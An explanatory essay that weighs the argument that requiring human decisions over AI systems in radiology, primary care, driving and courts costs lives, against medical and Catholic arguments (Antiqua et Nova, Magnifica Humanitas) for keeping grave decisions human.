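# Does insisting on human judgment cost lives? The outcome-based objection and religious duties to heal, rescue and avoid negligence

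## What the dispute is about

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems now read medical scans, drive taxis and estimate how likely a defendant is to commit another crime. Several religious authorities hold that human beings must still make grave decisions about people, and many doctors and lawmakers with no religious motive agree. The outcome-based objection is that requiring human judgment is wrong where it leads to more deaths or injuries than using the system would. The dispute is partly about facts, such as how often doctors and programs each miss a bleed in the brain, and partly about what people owe to those a mistake will hurt.

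AJMC (2026), a journal on managed care, describes a case in which a 50-year-old arrives at an emergency department with sudden neurological symptoms and signs of a possible stroke. The treating doctor wants to give t-PA, a drug that breaks up blood clots, but first orders a CT scan to rule out bleeding inside the skull, which t-PA could make worse. An AI system correctly flags the scan as abnormal. The radiologist who reads the scan finds no evidence of bleeding and overrules the flag. The patient receives t-PA and suffers irreversible brain damage.

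The patient is imaginary, part of a case used in *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice claims*, an experiment by Michael Bernstein, Brian Sheppard and colleagues in which 282 people acted as jurors and judged whether the radiologist had met the duty of care. Real cases of this kind are hard to find. Most malpractice claims settle out of court and leave no public record, according to Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*. Pozzi, Sand and Jongsma (2026) add in *The Ethics and Epistemology of Clinician-AI Disagreement in Medicine* that there seems to be little research on the harm that follows when a doctor wrongly overrules a correct system.

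Overrides, in which a person replaces the system's output with a different decision, are routine. Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, describe a large academic health system where software checks scans for pulmonary embolism, a blood clot that blocks arteries in the lungs. When the software flags a clot, it moves the scan to the top of the radiologist's queue and shows a bright orange alert, with a preview of the key image and a heat map over the suspicious region. The radiologist then reads the scan and writes a diagnosis, which may differ from the alert.

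The story of the brain scan is persuasive largely because we know the flag was correct, which the radiologist did not. On another day the flag might have been false, and a radiologist who trusted it would have left a patient with a clot without the drug that could dissolve it. One tragic override cannot show that a policy is wrong, so the objection has to rest on how often each kind of mistake happens across many patients.

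### The argument in five premises

The objection runs as follows:

1. On this task, the system errs less often than people do.
2. Requiring a person to make or approve each decision brings back, on balance, some of the errors that the system would have avoided.
3. Some of those errors kill.
4. Avoidable deaths need a justification.
5. The reasons that people give for human judgment do not supply one.

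If all five premises hold for a task, the requirement is wrong for that task. Premises 1 to 3 are empirical, and premises 4 and 5 are moral. The empirical premises could be true for brain scans but false for bail hearings. In *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?* (JAMA, 2026), Emanuel, Baker-Butler and colleagues defend versions of premises 1 and 2 for diagnosis and other cognitive work in medicine.

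Premise 1 needs a human benchmark, meaning the human error or crash rate under conditions comparable to the system's. For cars, people disagree about which drivers, roads and weather make a fair comparison. In criminal courts, the human error rate is itself hard to measure. A judge who keeps a defendant in jail never finds out whether that person would have offended if released, so nobody can simply count the mistakes. In medicine, people disagree about what the task includes. In Axios' *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI*, John Whyte, the chief executive of the American Medical Association, denies that performing a diagnostic test is the same as practicing medicine.

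A hypothetical case from Pozzi and colleagues shows why it matters how broadly the task is defined. A 75-year-old patient has a small clot in the lung and a history of gastrointestinal bleeding. An imaginary AI system recommends a full dose of blood thinners. The doctor, who has heard the patient's worries about bleeding, would rather give no treatment and monitor closely. Clinical guidelines allow either choice. Whether there is a clot is a matter of fact, but the better treatment depends partly on how this patient weighs the danger of the clot against the danger of bleeding. Until someone settles how to weigh them, it is unclear what "errs less often" means for the choice of treatment.

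Premise 2 concerns what happens when a person and a system work on the same case. A reviewing doctor corrects some of the system's mistakes and changes some of its correct outputs to wrong ones. The debate over whether a supervising physician helps or harms patients is about which happens more often. If the doctor corrects more errors than they introduce, the review reduces errors and premise 2 is false for that task, however good the system is. If they introduce more than they correct, the review adds errors, even though doctor and system together may still do better than the doctor alone.

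Many errors do no lasting harm, because a colleague or a second scan catches them in time or because the condition was mild. Others are deadly (premise 3). Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues cite death rates for pulmonary embolism of above 30 percent without treatment and below 10 percent with it. *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim 2026) describes a companion to the brain-scan case, also written for mock jurors, in which a radiologist sees no cancer on a lung scan that the system has correctly flagged, and the patient dies. Real policies affect statistical lives, meaning people who will be saved or lost but whom nobody can identify in advance. Accuracy figures alone cannot establish how many such people there are, and part of the disagreement in each field is over whether fewer errors have meant fewer deaths.

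Hardly anyone denies premise 4 outright, but people disagree about how heavy the burden of justification is. If a hospital forbids a system to act alone and its radiologist misses a bleed that the system would have found, the hospital did not cause the bleed, but it declined to use a means of finding it. Whether that omission is a wrong, and how serious, depends on one's view of culpable negligence and of the duties to heal and to rescue. Culpable negligence is a blameworthy failure to take care that one could and should have taken, which makes even unintended harm one's fault.

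Defenders of human decision-making respond to premise 5 by pointing to the need for someone to answer for the decision and, in court, to the possibility of mercy. These reasons need not be religious. UVA Research News' *The Crucial Responsibilities Doctors Must Never Offshore to AI* (2026) reports the view of two physicians, Parsons and Rodman, that weighing a patient's circumstances, accepting risk and answering for the outcome are responsibilities that AI cannot assume, however accurate it becomes. A defender may go further and treat human judgment as an exceptionless rule, one that holds whatever the consequences, in which case error rates make no difference. Anyone who thinks the rule may be broken to save lives has to return to premises 1 to 3 and ask whether breaking it would save any.

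### Four ways to share a decision

People and AI systems can share work in four basic ways, and what a requirement of human judgment rules out depends on which one is used. In the simplest, a human decides alone, as when a radiologist reads a brain scan without any AI output.

A human may also decide with a system's advice. The radiologist still forms a judgment from the images, with the system's flag as one more piece of evidence. The radiologist may read the scan once, after seeing the flag, or read it first without AI and then again with the flag. Bernstein and Sheppard's experiment included both versions. If the system's output conflicts with the doctor's judgment, the doctor can defer to the system, overrule it or ask another physician. Pozzi and colleagues object to making second opinions a general rule, since they take time that a patient with a clot in the lung may not have.

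The roles reverse when a human checks a system. The software produces a finding first, and the radiologist looks for faults in it, then accepts or overrides it. Finally, the system may act alone, with its output taking effect without a person deciding that case, which is called delegation. Pozzi and colleagues give the example of software that detects diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, from images, and they regard such standalone uses as the exception in medicine.

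The same four arrangements exist on the road: an unaided driver, a driver who hears a collision warning, a car that steers itself while a driver watches, and a driverless taxi. In court, they would be a judge alone, a judge who sees a risk score, a score that determines the outcome unless the judge objects, and automatic release or detention.

"Human in the loop" usually means that a person must make or approve each decision before it takes effect. A radiologist who has to sign every report is in the loop, whether the software advises her or reads the scan first. A driver who only watches a self-steering car is not, because nearly all of the car's maneuvers take effect before anyone has approved them. In medicine, "hybrid care" covers both software that advises and software that goes first, since in each case a clinician and an AI system contribute to the decision.

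Existing rules differ in how much human involvement they require. The Declaration of Montreal, a 2018 statement of principles for AI quoted by Pozzi and colleagues, requires a human being to make the final decision wherever a person's life, quality of life or reputation is at stake, if time and circumstance permit. The European Union's AI Act, which they also quote, requires that the people who oversee a high-risk system be able to disregard, override or reverse its output. The Montreal principle excludes delegation in ordinary circumstances, but a power to override still allows it, since a person may hold that power and never use it.

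Requiring human judgment still leaves a doctor free to use a program, so evidence that the program beats an unaided doctor does not by itself count against the requirement. The objection needs evidence that the program alone does better than the best arrangement in which a person still decides.

### Missed cases and false alarms

Any comparison of people and programs as readers of scans has to distinguish missed cases, where the reader overlooks a condition that is present, from false alarms, where the reader reports a condition that is absent. Researchers measure missed cases by sensitivity, the share of scans with the condition that the reader correctly identifies, and false alarms by specificity, the share of scans without the condition that the reader correctly clears.

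The harm from each of the two errors varies from field to field. In the brain-scan case, a patient whose bleed is missed gets a drug that may worsen it, while a false alarm may keep that drug from a patient who needs it. In cancer screening, a false alarm usually means more tests, expense and anxiety, and a missed tumor can be fatal. In court, a missed case means releasing a defendant who goes on to commit a violent crime, and a false alarm means jailing someone who would have harmed nobody.

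Accuracy, the share of all cases read correctly, does not show whether the errors are missed cases or false alarms. *Retrospective comparison of three commercial artificial intelligence algorithms* covers 3,902 head scans from an emergency radiology department, 176 of them with a confirmed bleed. A program that marked every one of these scans as clear would be right on 3,726 of them and miss every bleed. A program that found all 176 bleeds but raised false alarms on 176 clear scans would have the same accuracy.

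| Imagined reader | Missed bleeds | False alarms | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program that marks every scan clear | 176 | 0 | 95.5% |
| Program that finds every bleed | 0 | 176 | 95.5% |
| Program that finds every bleed, with a doctor who rejects some of its alarms | 10 | 76 | 97.8% |

The doctor in the bottom row reviews 352 alarms and rejects 110 of them, 100 rightly and 10 wrongly. Accuracy goes up, but the doctor has dismissed bleeds in ten patients that the program had found. So a human check can reduce the number of errors, as its defenders hope, and still lead to more deaths if the errors it adds are much worse than the ones it removes. Critics of the requirement face the same difficulty, because a system with fewer errors overall might make more of the deadly ones.

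People can also adjust the balance between the two errors. Many programs produce a score, and somebody chooses the threshold above which it counts as an alarm. A lower threshold catches more real cases but raises more false alarms. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a review of studies on breast-cancer screening, finds that whether AI leads clinics to call more or fewer women back for further tests appears to depend on the threshold and on how clinics resolve disagreements, rather than on the algorithm. So even when a system acts alone, somebody has already judged which mistakes are worse, once for all patients instead of patient by patient.

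### The three positions

Critics of the requirement accept all five premises, at least for tasks they think systems do better than people, and would let the system act alone on those tasks. Religious authorities who require a human decision reject premise 5 because they hold that responsibility for grave decisions about people belongs to human beings, who may not hand it to a machine. The Vatican's *Antiqua et Nova* (2025) rejects the premise for the treatment of patients. Other believers think their own tradition favors the more accurate system, since the tradition commands them to heal and rescue and counts the neglect of a better means as a fault.

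## The critics' case against a required human decision

In August 2026, *JAMA*, the journal of the American Medical Association, published *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?*, an opinion essay that angered many doctors. Its authors are the bioethicist Ezekiel Emanuel, a former White House adviser on health policy; Abe Baker-Butler, a research fellow at the University of Pennsylvania; the investor Vinod Khosla; and Khosla's son Neal, who runs Curai Health, an online primary-care company. They argue that once AI alone is consistently better than doctors at a task, a supervising doctor makes care worse. Other critics make related arguments about places with too few specialists and about cars.

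### Why a supervisor might make care worse

The essay concerns five tasks: drawing out information from patients, listing possible diagnoses, choosing tests, prescribing treatment in line with guidelines, and managing chronic disease. It exempts one specialty, radiology. According to epocrates' *Will AI alone best physician-AI collaboration?* (2026), the essay holds that doctors and AI still work best together there, because AI alone has not reliably beaten radiologists. Its argument therefore doesn't cover the radiologist who wrongly overruled a flag on a brain scan.

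The argument has two steps. The first is that AI already rivals or beats doctors at the five tasks. The evidence comes mostly from simulated patients and written cases. Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026) describes several of the studies. In one, physicians judged 159 simulated consultations on how well the patient's complaint was drawn out. They rated Google's AMIE, a program that interviews patients, favorably 97 percent of the time, and human doctors 50 percent of the time. In another, OpenAI's o3 model ranked the correct diagnosis first in 60 percent of 377 complex cases, while 20 internists did so in 15.9 percent of a subset of 302. A Microsoft system found the right diagnosis about four times as often as doctors did, but those doctors had to work without colleagues, textbooks or the internet, which makes them a poor benchmark.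 In one trial with real patients, people with type 2 diabetes who adjusted their insulin with a voice-based AI reached the best dose in a median of 15 days, compared with more than 56 days under standard care.

Companies have since replaced the models in many of these studies, so the results probably understate what AI can do with a written case. They are weaker evidence of how it would perform in a clinic. Southwick (2026), in *Ezekiel Emanuel*, reports the cardiologist Eric Topol's objection that AI's superiority remains unproven until someone tests it in real practice. Emanuel agrees that such tests are needed, and blames their scarcity on the lack of rules for approving autonomous systems, paying for their work and assigning liability for their mistakes. If Emanuel is right, requiring a doctor in every case also blocks the trials that could show whether the doctor is needed.

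The second step in the critics' argument is that adding a doctor to a better system lowers its performance. They cite studies of human-AI teams, including an analysis of 106 experiments, and offer two explanations. One is algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject an algorithm's advice even after learning that it is more accurate. This tendency appears in about three quarters of studies on the subject and is strongest among highly trained experts. The other is deskilling, in which doctors who leave a task to AI get less practice at it and become worse at catching the AI's mistakes. Researchers have documented a loss of skill among endoscopists who used AI during colonoscopies.

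### An invented example

A conscientious reviewer can increase the number of deaths, as an example with invented numbers illustrates. Suppose that 10,000 patients have the same serious illness, and that one in ten of those whose illness is missed dies. A doctor working alone misses 1,500 cases, and an AI system misses 800. The hospital requires a doctor to review every output before it takes effect. The reviewing doctor corrects 200 of the system's 800 misses but overturns 600 of its 9,200 correct calls, which brings the total to 1,200 misses. On these figures, 120 patients die with the review, compared with 80 if the system works alone and 150 if the doctor does.

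| Invented arrangement | Missed patients | Deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor alone | 1,500 | 150 |
| System, with a doctor reviewing each case | 1,200 | 120 |
| System alone | 800 | 80 |

In this example, 40 more patients die with review than without it. The hospital may still consider its policy a success, because 30 fewer patients die than when doctors worked unaided. Critics reply that the hospital should compare the policy with the best available alternative, not with the past.

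The example follows a general rule. Let *e* be the system's error rate, *r* the share of its errors that the reviewer corrects, and *s* the share of its correct calls that the reviewer spoils. Review removes errors in a fraction *e* × *r* of all cases and adds errors in a fraction (1 − *e*) × *s*. The error rate after review is therefore

*e* − *e* × *r* + (1 − *e*) × *s*

and review helps only if

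*e* × *r* > (1 − *e*) × *s*.

In the example, *e* is 0.08, *r* is 0.25 and *s* is about 0.065. The left side is 0.02 and the right side is 0.06, and the difference of 0.04 accounts for the 400 extra misses. Review reduces errors only if more than half of the doctor's overrides are right. Here the doctor overrides 800 calls and is right in 200 of them.

The same inequality shows why a more accurate system is harder to supervise. If the system errs in 8 percent of cases, the reviewer must be more than 11.5 times as likely to correct a wrong call as to spoil a right one to reduce errors overall. At an error rate of 1 percent, the figure is 99. In the interview with Southwick, Emanuel imagines an AI that is right 99.9 percent of the time, for which the figure is 999. Algorithm aversion raises *s* and deskilling lowers *r*, so both make the condition harder to meet.

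However, doctors may overrule a system less often as they learn to trust it. A doctor who never overrules it doesn't change the results, so the review wastes time but isn't dangerous. The condition also doesn't include the doctor's own error rate, which is 15 percent in the example. A doctor who is worse than the system overall can still improve its results by overruling it mainly where it is wrong, perhaps after noticing something in the examination that never reached the patient's record. So the superiority of AI alone doesn't show that a supervisor does harm. The paper's comparison with chess suggests as much. A computer beat the world champion in 1997 and an unaided human last beat an unaided computer in 2005, but the paper dates the defeat of the best human-computer teams to 2017 or before. For some years, the computer may have been better than the person, and the two together better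 still.

The number of errors a doctor can correct also depends on where the case comes from. The oncologist Vinay Prasad finds it entirely plausible that doctors who override AI could worsen outcomes. A reader replying to Prasad objects that, in the studies, a human expert has assembled and checked each case, so the doctor has few false facts to catch. Real records contain old mistakes that later notes repeat, and a doctor who questions the patient may find them. If so, *r* would be higher in a clinic than in an experiment.

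The example also assumes that every miss is equally deadly. Suppose half of the 200 patients the reviewer rescues would otherwise have died, while one in ten of the 600 the reviewer fails will die. Review then prevents 100 deaths and causes 60, even though it still produces 400 more misses. To show that review increases deaths, critics need to know which patients it helps as well as how many.

### The doctors' reply, and the authors' interests

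The AMA calls AI "augmented intelligence" to stress that it should assist doctors, and the American College of Physicians says it should not replace their decisions. In the week the essay appeared, the AMA released a framework that makes physicians responsible for balancing competing risks and fitting decisions to each patient's circumstances and goals. The Medical Republic's *JAMA editors hallucinating, not AI* reports that the AMA's chief executive, John Whyte, replied to Emanuel on LinkedIn that "medicine is not a collection of tasks". That is a good reason to keep doctors in medicine, but a weaker one to make a doctor approve every diagnosis, since a doctor could help a patient choose a treatment after a program had made the diagnosis alone.

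Another objection is that better performance on tasks may not make patients healthier. In *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD*, Ranji cites a randomized trial in Kenyan primary-care clinics, where an AI system that advised clinicians improved their records of diagnoses and treatment plans but did not reduce treatment failure. Better scores are therefore not enough to show that lives were saved. However, the trial did not test AI alone, and Emanuel could answer that the clinicians were free to ignore good advice.

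Three of the four authors have financial ties to the industry. Neal Khosla's company could profit from looser rules on autonomous care. Vinod Khosla has invested in that company and was an early investor in OpenAI. Emanuel is a venture partner at Oak HC/FT, an investment firm with holdings in health care. Vinod Khosla also has money in supervised care. In Khosla Ventures' later essay *Medicine Needs to Get Serious About AI*, he discloses an investment in a start-up co-founded by his son where doctors supervise AI assistants. Prasad notes that most *JAMA* essays come from people who profit from what they recommend. These interests are a reason to check how the authors chose their studies. They reportedly set aside an analysis of 83 studies that found no clear advantage for AI, because 80 of those studies used older versions of ChatGPT. But their condition for useful review holds regardless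 of their financial interests.

The essay names Robert Wachter, who heads the department of medicine at the University of California, San Francisco, as an opponent. It attributes to his book *A Giant Leap* the view that doctors aided by AI will provide the highest tier of care and AI alone will provide the "economy class". Wachter predicts something similar in Tradeoffs' *We can't afford all these humans* (2026), where he compares a basic level of AI care to coach on an airplane. He describes this care as safe, generally effective and not very personal, with human care for those who can pay more.

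Wachter is less sure than the essay implies that a doctor improves the diagnosis. In Health Populi's *Dr. Wachter bets on a giant leap for AI in health care* (2026), he asks what should follow if studies show that the doctor makes the doctor-AI pair perform worse, and says nobody yet knows. He would already consider letting AI diagnose and prescribe for high blood pressure, high cholesterol or a urinary tract infection. He wants doctors for complex illness and for frightened patients, who he thinks benefit from another person in ways a diagnostic score would not show.

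### When there is no specialist to ask

Wachter accepts AI care partly because many patients have no doctor to see. He cites a study that found a primary-care doctor would need about 27 hours a day to keep records and provide all the care that guidelines recommend. When doctors are this scarce, requiring human judgment can do harm even if human review improves every decision.

Muyskens, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *When can we Kick (Some) Humans "Out of the Loop"?*, develop this argument using the example of Spine AI, a program built by researchers in Singapore. It uses MRI scans to measure lumbar spinal stenosis, a narrowing of the lower spine that can cause severe back pain. Muyskens and colleagues would let such a program read scans without a radiologist if it is at least as accurate as human experts, its errors carry little risk, and the gains in speed, accuracy and cost are large. A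 surgeon would still examine the patient and decide whether to operate.

Critics call the benefits lost by insisting on a radiologist opportunity costs. In poor countries, patients can wait months for a result, and some scans go unread. For those patients, the choice is between having a program read the scan and having nobody read it. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 1,000 patients have a serious condition and the available radiologists can review only 300 of their scans. The program alone would miss 80 of the 1,000. With review, it would miss only 12 of the 300, half its usual rate, but the other 700 patients would get no diagnosis. Requiring review would therefore leave 712 patients undiagnosed instead of 80.

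Requiring a human decision sacrifices less in a richer health system. Muyskens and colleagues report that Spine AI cuts a radiologist's reporting time from about ten minutes per scan to three. With about 67,000 such scans a year in Singapore, that saves about 7,800 hours, and a radiologist still checks each scan. Removing the radiologist would save about 3,350 more hours, so more than two-thirds of the possible saving comes from giving radiologists the program.

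Nakamura, Sonoda and colleagues (2024), radiologists at the University of Tokyo Hospital and Jichi Medical University, published a reply titled *It is Not Time to Kick Out Radiologists*. They write that about 5 percent of lumbar MRI scans show something important outside the spine, such as a tumor at the edge of the image. A radiologist would warn the patient's doctor, but Spine AI only measures the spine. They add that a program's accuracy can fall when a hospital buys new scanners or changes its settings. For countries with few radiologists, they recommend teleradiology, in which specialists elsewhere read the scans.

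The point about tumors is serious because it shows that the program and the radiologist perform different tasks. It matters less where no one would otherwise read the scan, since a program that finds only stenosis still finds cases that would be missed. Teleradiology needs radiologists with time to spare, and Wachter says that UCSF, though wealthy, cannot hire them fast enough.

Muyskens and colleagues chose spinal stenosis partly because it does not usually kill. Since their argument is limited to low-risk cases, they would need a further argument to recommend the same for a deadly disease. But they also mention a Hong Kong trial of a program that looked for bleeding inside the skull with no person checking its results. Where a missed bleed can kill and no radiologist is available, using the program alone and waiting for a human both carry a high risk.

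### From a human driver to a forbidden one

The philosophers Robert Sparrow and Mark Howard go further than Emanuel and argue that the law should eventually forbid human driving. They think that selling driverless cars is wrong as long as the cars are more dangerous than human drivers, but that once the cars pose less risk to third parties, human driving becomes wrong and should become illegal. It may be acceptable for people to risk their own lives, but a person who takes the wheel from a safer machine also puts other road users at extra risk without their consent. Sparrow and Howard compare this to drunk driving and say human drivers would be "the moral equivalent of drunk robots".

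One might defend human driving by pointing out that we accept other avoidable risks on the road. Lower speed limits would save lives, yet few people think it immoral to drive at the present ones. Sparrow and Howard concede that the law tolerates such risks, but they think the public resents those that are not needed for getting around conveniently. Driving more slowly is less convenient, whereas a driverless car is supposed to provide the same journey with less danger and effort. If Sparrow and Howard are right, only the pleasure or pride of driving is left to weigh against the added risk. They still expect a gradual change, in which new cars come without manual controls while people go on driving their old ones.

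The critics also oppose the compromise of a car that drives itself while a person watches. They argue that when a car is 99.9 percent reliable, an ordinary supervisor soon stops paying attention. Understanding the situation again takes at least two seconds and may take more than thirty, which is too long if a child runs into the road. In such emergencies, the supervisor may correct almost no errors.

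Researchers sometimes end a medical trial early because a treatment works so well that it would be unethical to keep giving other patients a placebo. In a 2025 essay for *The New York Times*, Jonathan Slotkin, a neurosurgeon who works at a trauma center, argued that the crash record of Waymo, a driverless taxi company, is that striking, and that there is therefore a duty to expand the use of such cars quickly. He noted that more than 39,000 Americans had died in crashes the previous year. The analogy assumes a comparison as clean as a trial's, but nobody randomly assigned journeys to Waymo's cars and human drivers the way researchers assign patients to treatment or placebo.

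Schneier, in *AI vs. Human Drivers*, sets Slotkin's analogy beside an opposite one from the book *Driving Intelligence*. One of the book's authors argues that a drug trial with as many deaths as the road tests of autonomous vehicles would surely have been stopped. This misdescribes how trials work, because people die in many cancer trials and what matters is whether more die with the drug than without it. The analogy is stronger on consent. Patients agree to join a trial, while pedestrians never agreed to share the road with experimental cars, although they never agreed to share it with tired or drunk drivers either.

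In NHPR's interview *Why one trauma doctor sees self-driving cars as a 'public health breakthrough'* (2025), the host Ailsa Chang asks Slotkin whether it is illogical to want a human who can intervene. Slotkin replies that people naturally fear what they cannot control, and that some trust themselves to drive after two drinks but fear a robot that is statistically safer than they are. Chang also raises reports that Waymo's cars had illegally passed stopped school buses. Slotkin takes this seriously but says the company could correct the fault with a software update, while human drivers do the same thing hundreds of thousands of times a year out of impatience. However, because the cars share software, every car may have the same fault until the update arrives.

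### Why the objection need not be utilitarian

The objection depends on the premise that avoidable deaths require a justification, which at least two ordinary duties support. This premise is much weaker than utilitarianism, the view that the right act is the one with the best total consequences, so that a large enough benefit to some people can justify grave harm to others. The objection can sound utilitarian because it relies on counts of deaths, and the many people who reject utilitarianism, including many religious believers, may wrongly think they can dismiss the objection for the same reasons.

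One is the duty to rescue someone when you can save their life with little sacrifice. In the invented hospital, the system is already running, and accepting its output without review would save 40 lives as well as the doctors' time. Many religious traditions teach a duty to rescue, and anyone who believes in it has to explain why the hospital may let those patients die. The other, which Sparrow and Howard rely on, is the duty not to expose people to needless risk. Requiring review raises each patient's chance of a missed diagnosis from 8 to 12 percent. A patient could object to that extra risk to themselves without considering anyone else's welfare.

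Dropping the review leaves some patients worse off, namely the 200 whose missed diagnoses the doctor would have corrected. A common complaint about utilitarianism is that it sacrifices some people for others in this way. But if nobody can tell beforehand who the 200 are, each of the 10,000 patients has a lower risk without the review, and so has their own reason to prefer the system alone.

This reply fails where some people can tell that they would be safer with a human. Sparrow and Howard recognize that because a small number of young or reckless drivers cause most road deaths, a driverless car could be safer than the average driver and still be more dangerous than most drivers. Requiring careful drivers to use it would raise their own risk in order to protect others. Utilitarians would accept that, but followers of Kant, who hold that each person must count as an end in themselves, might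 not. Sparrow and Howard expect engineers to bring driverless cars quickly from the average driver's level of safety to the best driver's. Medicine has a similar problem. Medical Economics mentions a few studies in which doctors did at least as well as AI, including some on patients with unusual symptoms. A hospital that can recognize such patients could keep a doctor's review for them and drop it for everyone else.

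A duty to rescue also has limits. Most people who accept one would not let a surgeon kill a healthy person to save five others with the organs. A defender of human judgment can therefore admit that some people die because a human decision is required, and still hold that it is wrong to hand some decisions to a program, whatever the benefit. The defender then has to explain why it is wrong to let a program diagnose a stroke, since the program does not save the patient by harming someone else.

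## The religious case for keeping the decision human

In *Antiqua et Nova*, a note on AI that two of its offices issued in January 2025 with Pope Francis's approval, the Vatican welcomes AI as a help in diagnosis but forbids handing decisions about treatment over to it. Its main reason has little to do with how often machines make mistakes.

### What *Antiqua et Nova* forbids

Six of the note's 117 numbered paragraphs, nos. 71 to 76, deal with health care. They begin with the duty of health workers to act like the Good Samaritan, the traveler in Jesus' parable who stops to help a wounded stranger. According to no. 72, AI has great potential to assist diagnosis, offer new treatments and bring care to people who are isolated or marginalized. No. 73 is an objection to AI that replaces the relationship between patients and those who care for them, because leaving sick people to deal with a machine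 would risk deepening the loneliness that often comes with illness. Under no. 74, decisions about a patient's treatment, and the responsibility for them, must stay with human beings and "should never be delegated to AI". The last two paragraphs concern justice, including the danger that AI will ration care mainly by cost or give the best of it to the rich.

The prohibition covers treatment but not diagnosis. In the brain-scan case, checking for blood inside the skull is part of diagnosis, while giving the clot-dissolving drug is a treatment decision. A hospital could therefore let a program read the scan alone and still comply with the wording of no. 74, as long as a doctor decided whether to give the drug. But the doctor might have little left to decide, having chosen the drug before ordering the scan. The word "assisting" in no. 72 suggests a clinician who stays involved in the diagnosis,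 but the passage praises assistance without prohibiting a program from doing more.

Emanuel and his co-authors want AI to take over five tasks once it is consistently better at them. No. 74 plainly rules out two of these, prescribing in line with guidelines and managing chronic disease. It does not cover interviewing patients or listing possible diagnoses, although a program that interviewed patients in place of a doctor might conflict with no. 73. It is less clear whether no. 74 rules out the voice-based program that helped people with diabetes adjust their insulin. No. 74 requires the decision to remain with "the human person", and a patient who follows a program's advice is a human person. But the paragraph is about what medical professionals owe to people in their care, so the patient's agreement probably would not be an acceptable substitute for a clinician's judgment.

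Where doctors are scarce, no. 73 is easier to satisfy than no. 74. A patient whose scan would otherwise go unread has no relationship with a radiologist for a program to replace, so no. 73 gives little reason to object if a program reads the scan. If a surgeon still decides whether to operate, a program like Spine AI could satisfy no. 74 as well. But as worded, no. 74 bars a program from choosing the treatment even when there is no doctor to choose it.

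### From answering for a decision to making it

The authors give a reason for the rule. With help from earlier paragraphs of the note, it amounts to this argument:

1. Someone must be responsible for decisions that affect patients' lives.
2. Only human beings can be responsible, because only they are moral agents, who choose freely and accept the consequences.
3. Being responsible for a treatment decision requires using one's own skill and intelligence to reach it, while respecting the patient's dignity and need for informed consent.
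4. So a human being must make the decision and may not delegate it.

The first two steps would not support the ban by themselves. They show that a human being must answer for what happens to the patient, but a hospital director can answer for a program's decisions without making them, just as she answers for operations she never sees. The Vatican accepts something close to this in no. 46, which holds people who use AI and follow its results responsible for the power they have delegated. If people remain responsible for what they delegate, the need for a responsible person is not by itself a reason to forbid delegation. The Vatican also worries, in no. 44, that when many people share in building and using a system, nobody will be able to tell who is at fault, but clear rules on liability could largely address this.

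The argument therefore depends on step 3. A critic will say that a doctor who uses all her intelligence will notice when a program makes better decisions than she does, and will let it decide. A defender can reply that the director who approves a program decides for thousands of patients at once without knowing any of them. If a treatment goes wrong, the family may ask why anyone thought it was right for their father, and the director can say only that the program has a good record. On this view, the hospital owes each patient someone who has considered that patient's case.

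The reply is convincing for the 75-year-old who had a clot in the lung and feared bleeding, because guidelines allowed more than one option. It is less convincing where the diagnosis leaves only one reasonable treatment. In such a case, even a careful doctor will either choose the treatment the program already recommended or make a mistake.

The footnote to no. 74 cites two of Francis's speeches. In one, from 2023, he asked for caution about delegating judgments to algorithms, partly out of hope that people can change. He was speaking of social and economic decisions, and caution is weaker than a ban. In the other, from 2024, he told G7 leaders that decision-making must always be left to the human person, because people who could no longer decide about their own lives would have a future without hope. This is a strong reason to protect a patient's choices, but a patient who freely chooses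 to rely on a program can still choose.

In November 2025, the Pontifical Academy for Life, the Vatican's body for bioethics, and FIAMC, the world federation of Catholic medical associations, applied the rule to medical practice. Their *Statement for the International Congress AI and Medicine* (2025), which Renzo Pegoraro signed for the Academy and Bernard Ars for the federation, quotes no. 74 and goes beyond it. Pegoraro and Ars want AI to remain subordinate to the physician's clinical reasoning, which includes diagnosis as well as treatment. A program may recognize patterns, estimate risks and support decisions, but doctors should be able to explain how it reached its recommendations and should always question them "from outside".

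Always questioning a good system can harm patients if it leads to many wrong overrides. Pegoraro and Ars also want AI to improve patients' outcomes, but they do not discuss what a doctor should do if the questioning makes outcomes worse. In discussing liability, they distinguish errors that come from a doctor's misuse of a system from errors for which only the hospital or the AI company is to blame. If a company can be wholly to blame for an injury, then someone can be answerable for it without having judged the patient's case, which step 3 denies.

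Catholic hospital ethicists have since proposed a milder wording. Catholic Health World's *'AI must have ethical inspiration'* (2026) reports on a conference in Boston where the moral theologian Daniel Daly asked participants to support a list of principles. Under one of them, human decision-makers must remain accountable for all health care actions, and professionals should not delegate "moral responsibility" to algorithms. Read literally, this would let a hospital delegate a decision to an algorithm as long as a named person answers for it.

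Catholic hospitals have practical reasons to want some latitude in using AI. CommonSpirit, a Catholic system with 138 hospitals, has deployed hundreds of AI applications, according to Catholic Health World's *Ministry leaders say encyclical on artificial intelligence provides valuable direction* (2026). One of them contests insurers' refusals to pay. It reviews 3,500 claims a week, compared with the 30 to 50 a person could review, and sends draft letters to the hospital's staff. No one at the conference seems to have thought that a person should first read all 3,500 charts.

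### A rule about war, or about every irreversible decision?

Pope Leo XIV, Francis's successor, published his first encyclical, *Magnifica Humanitas*, in May 2026. An encyclical is a papal letter on Church teaching and carries more authority than a note from Vatican offices. This one covers AI at length but medicine only briefly. *Pope Leo encyclical on AI shows need for humanity in healthcare* (Christian, 2026) is based on an interview with Daly, who finds no ready-made solutions in the encyclical outside a "very pointed" section on war. Daly thinks Leo otherwise offers values to guide a discussion that others must carry on.

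Some of those values bear on any grave decision. Leo writes in no. 99 that AI systems have no conscience, and in no. 105 he calls for responsibility at every stage. In no. 106, he argues that a slower pace can be responsible care. None of this forbids delegation, but his argument in no. 106 is one answer to Slotkin's call for a rapid expansion of driverless taxis. Going slowly is responsible if engineers use the time to find and fix faults, though more people will die during the delay if the cars really are safer.

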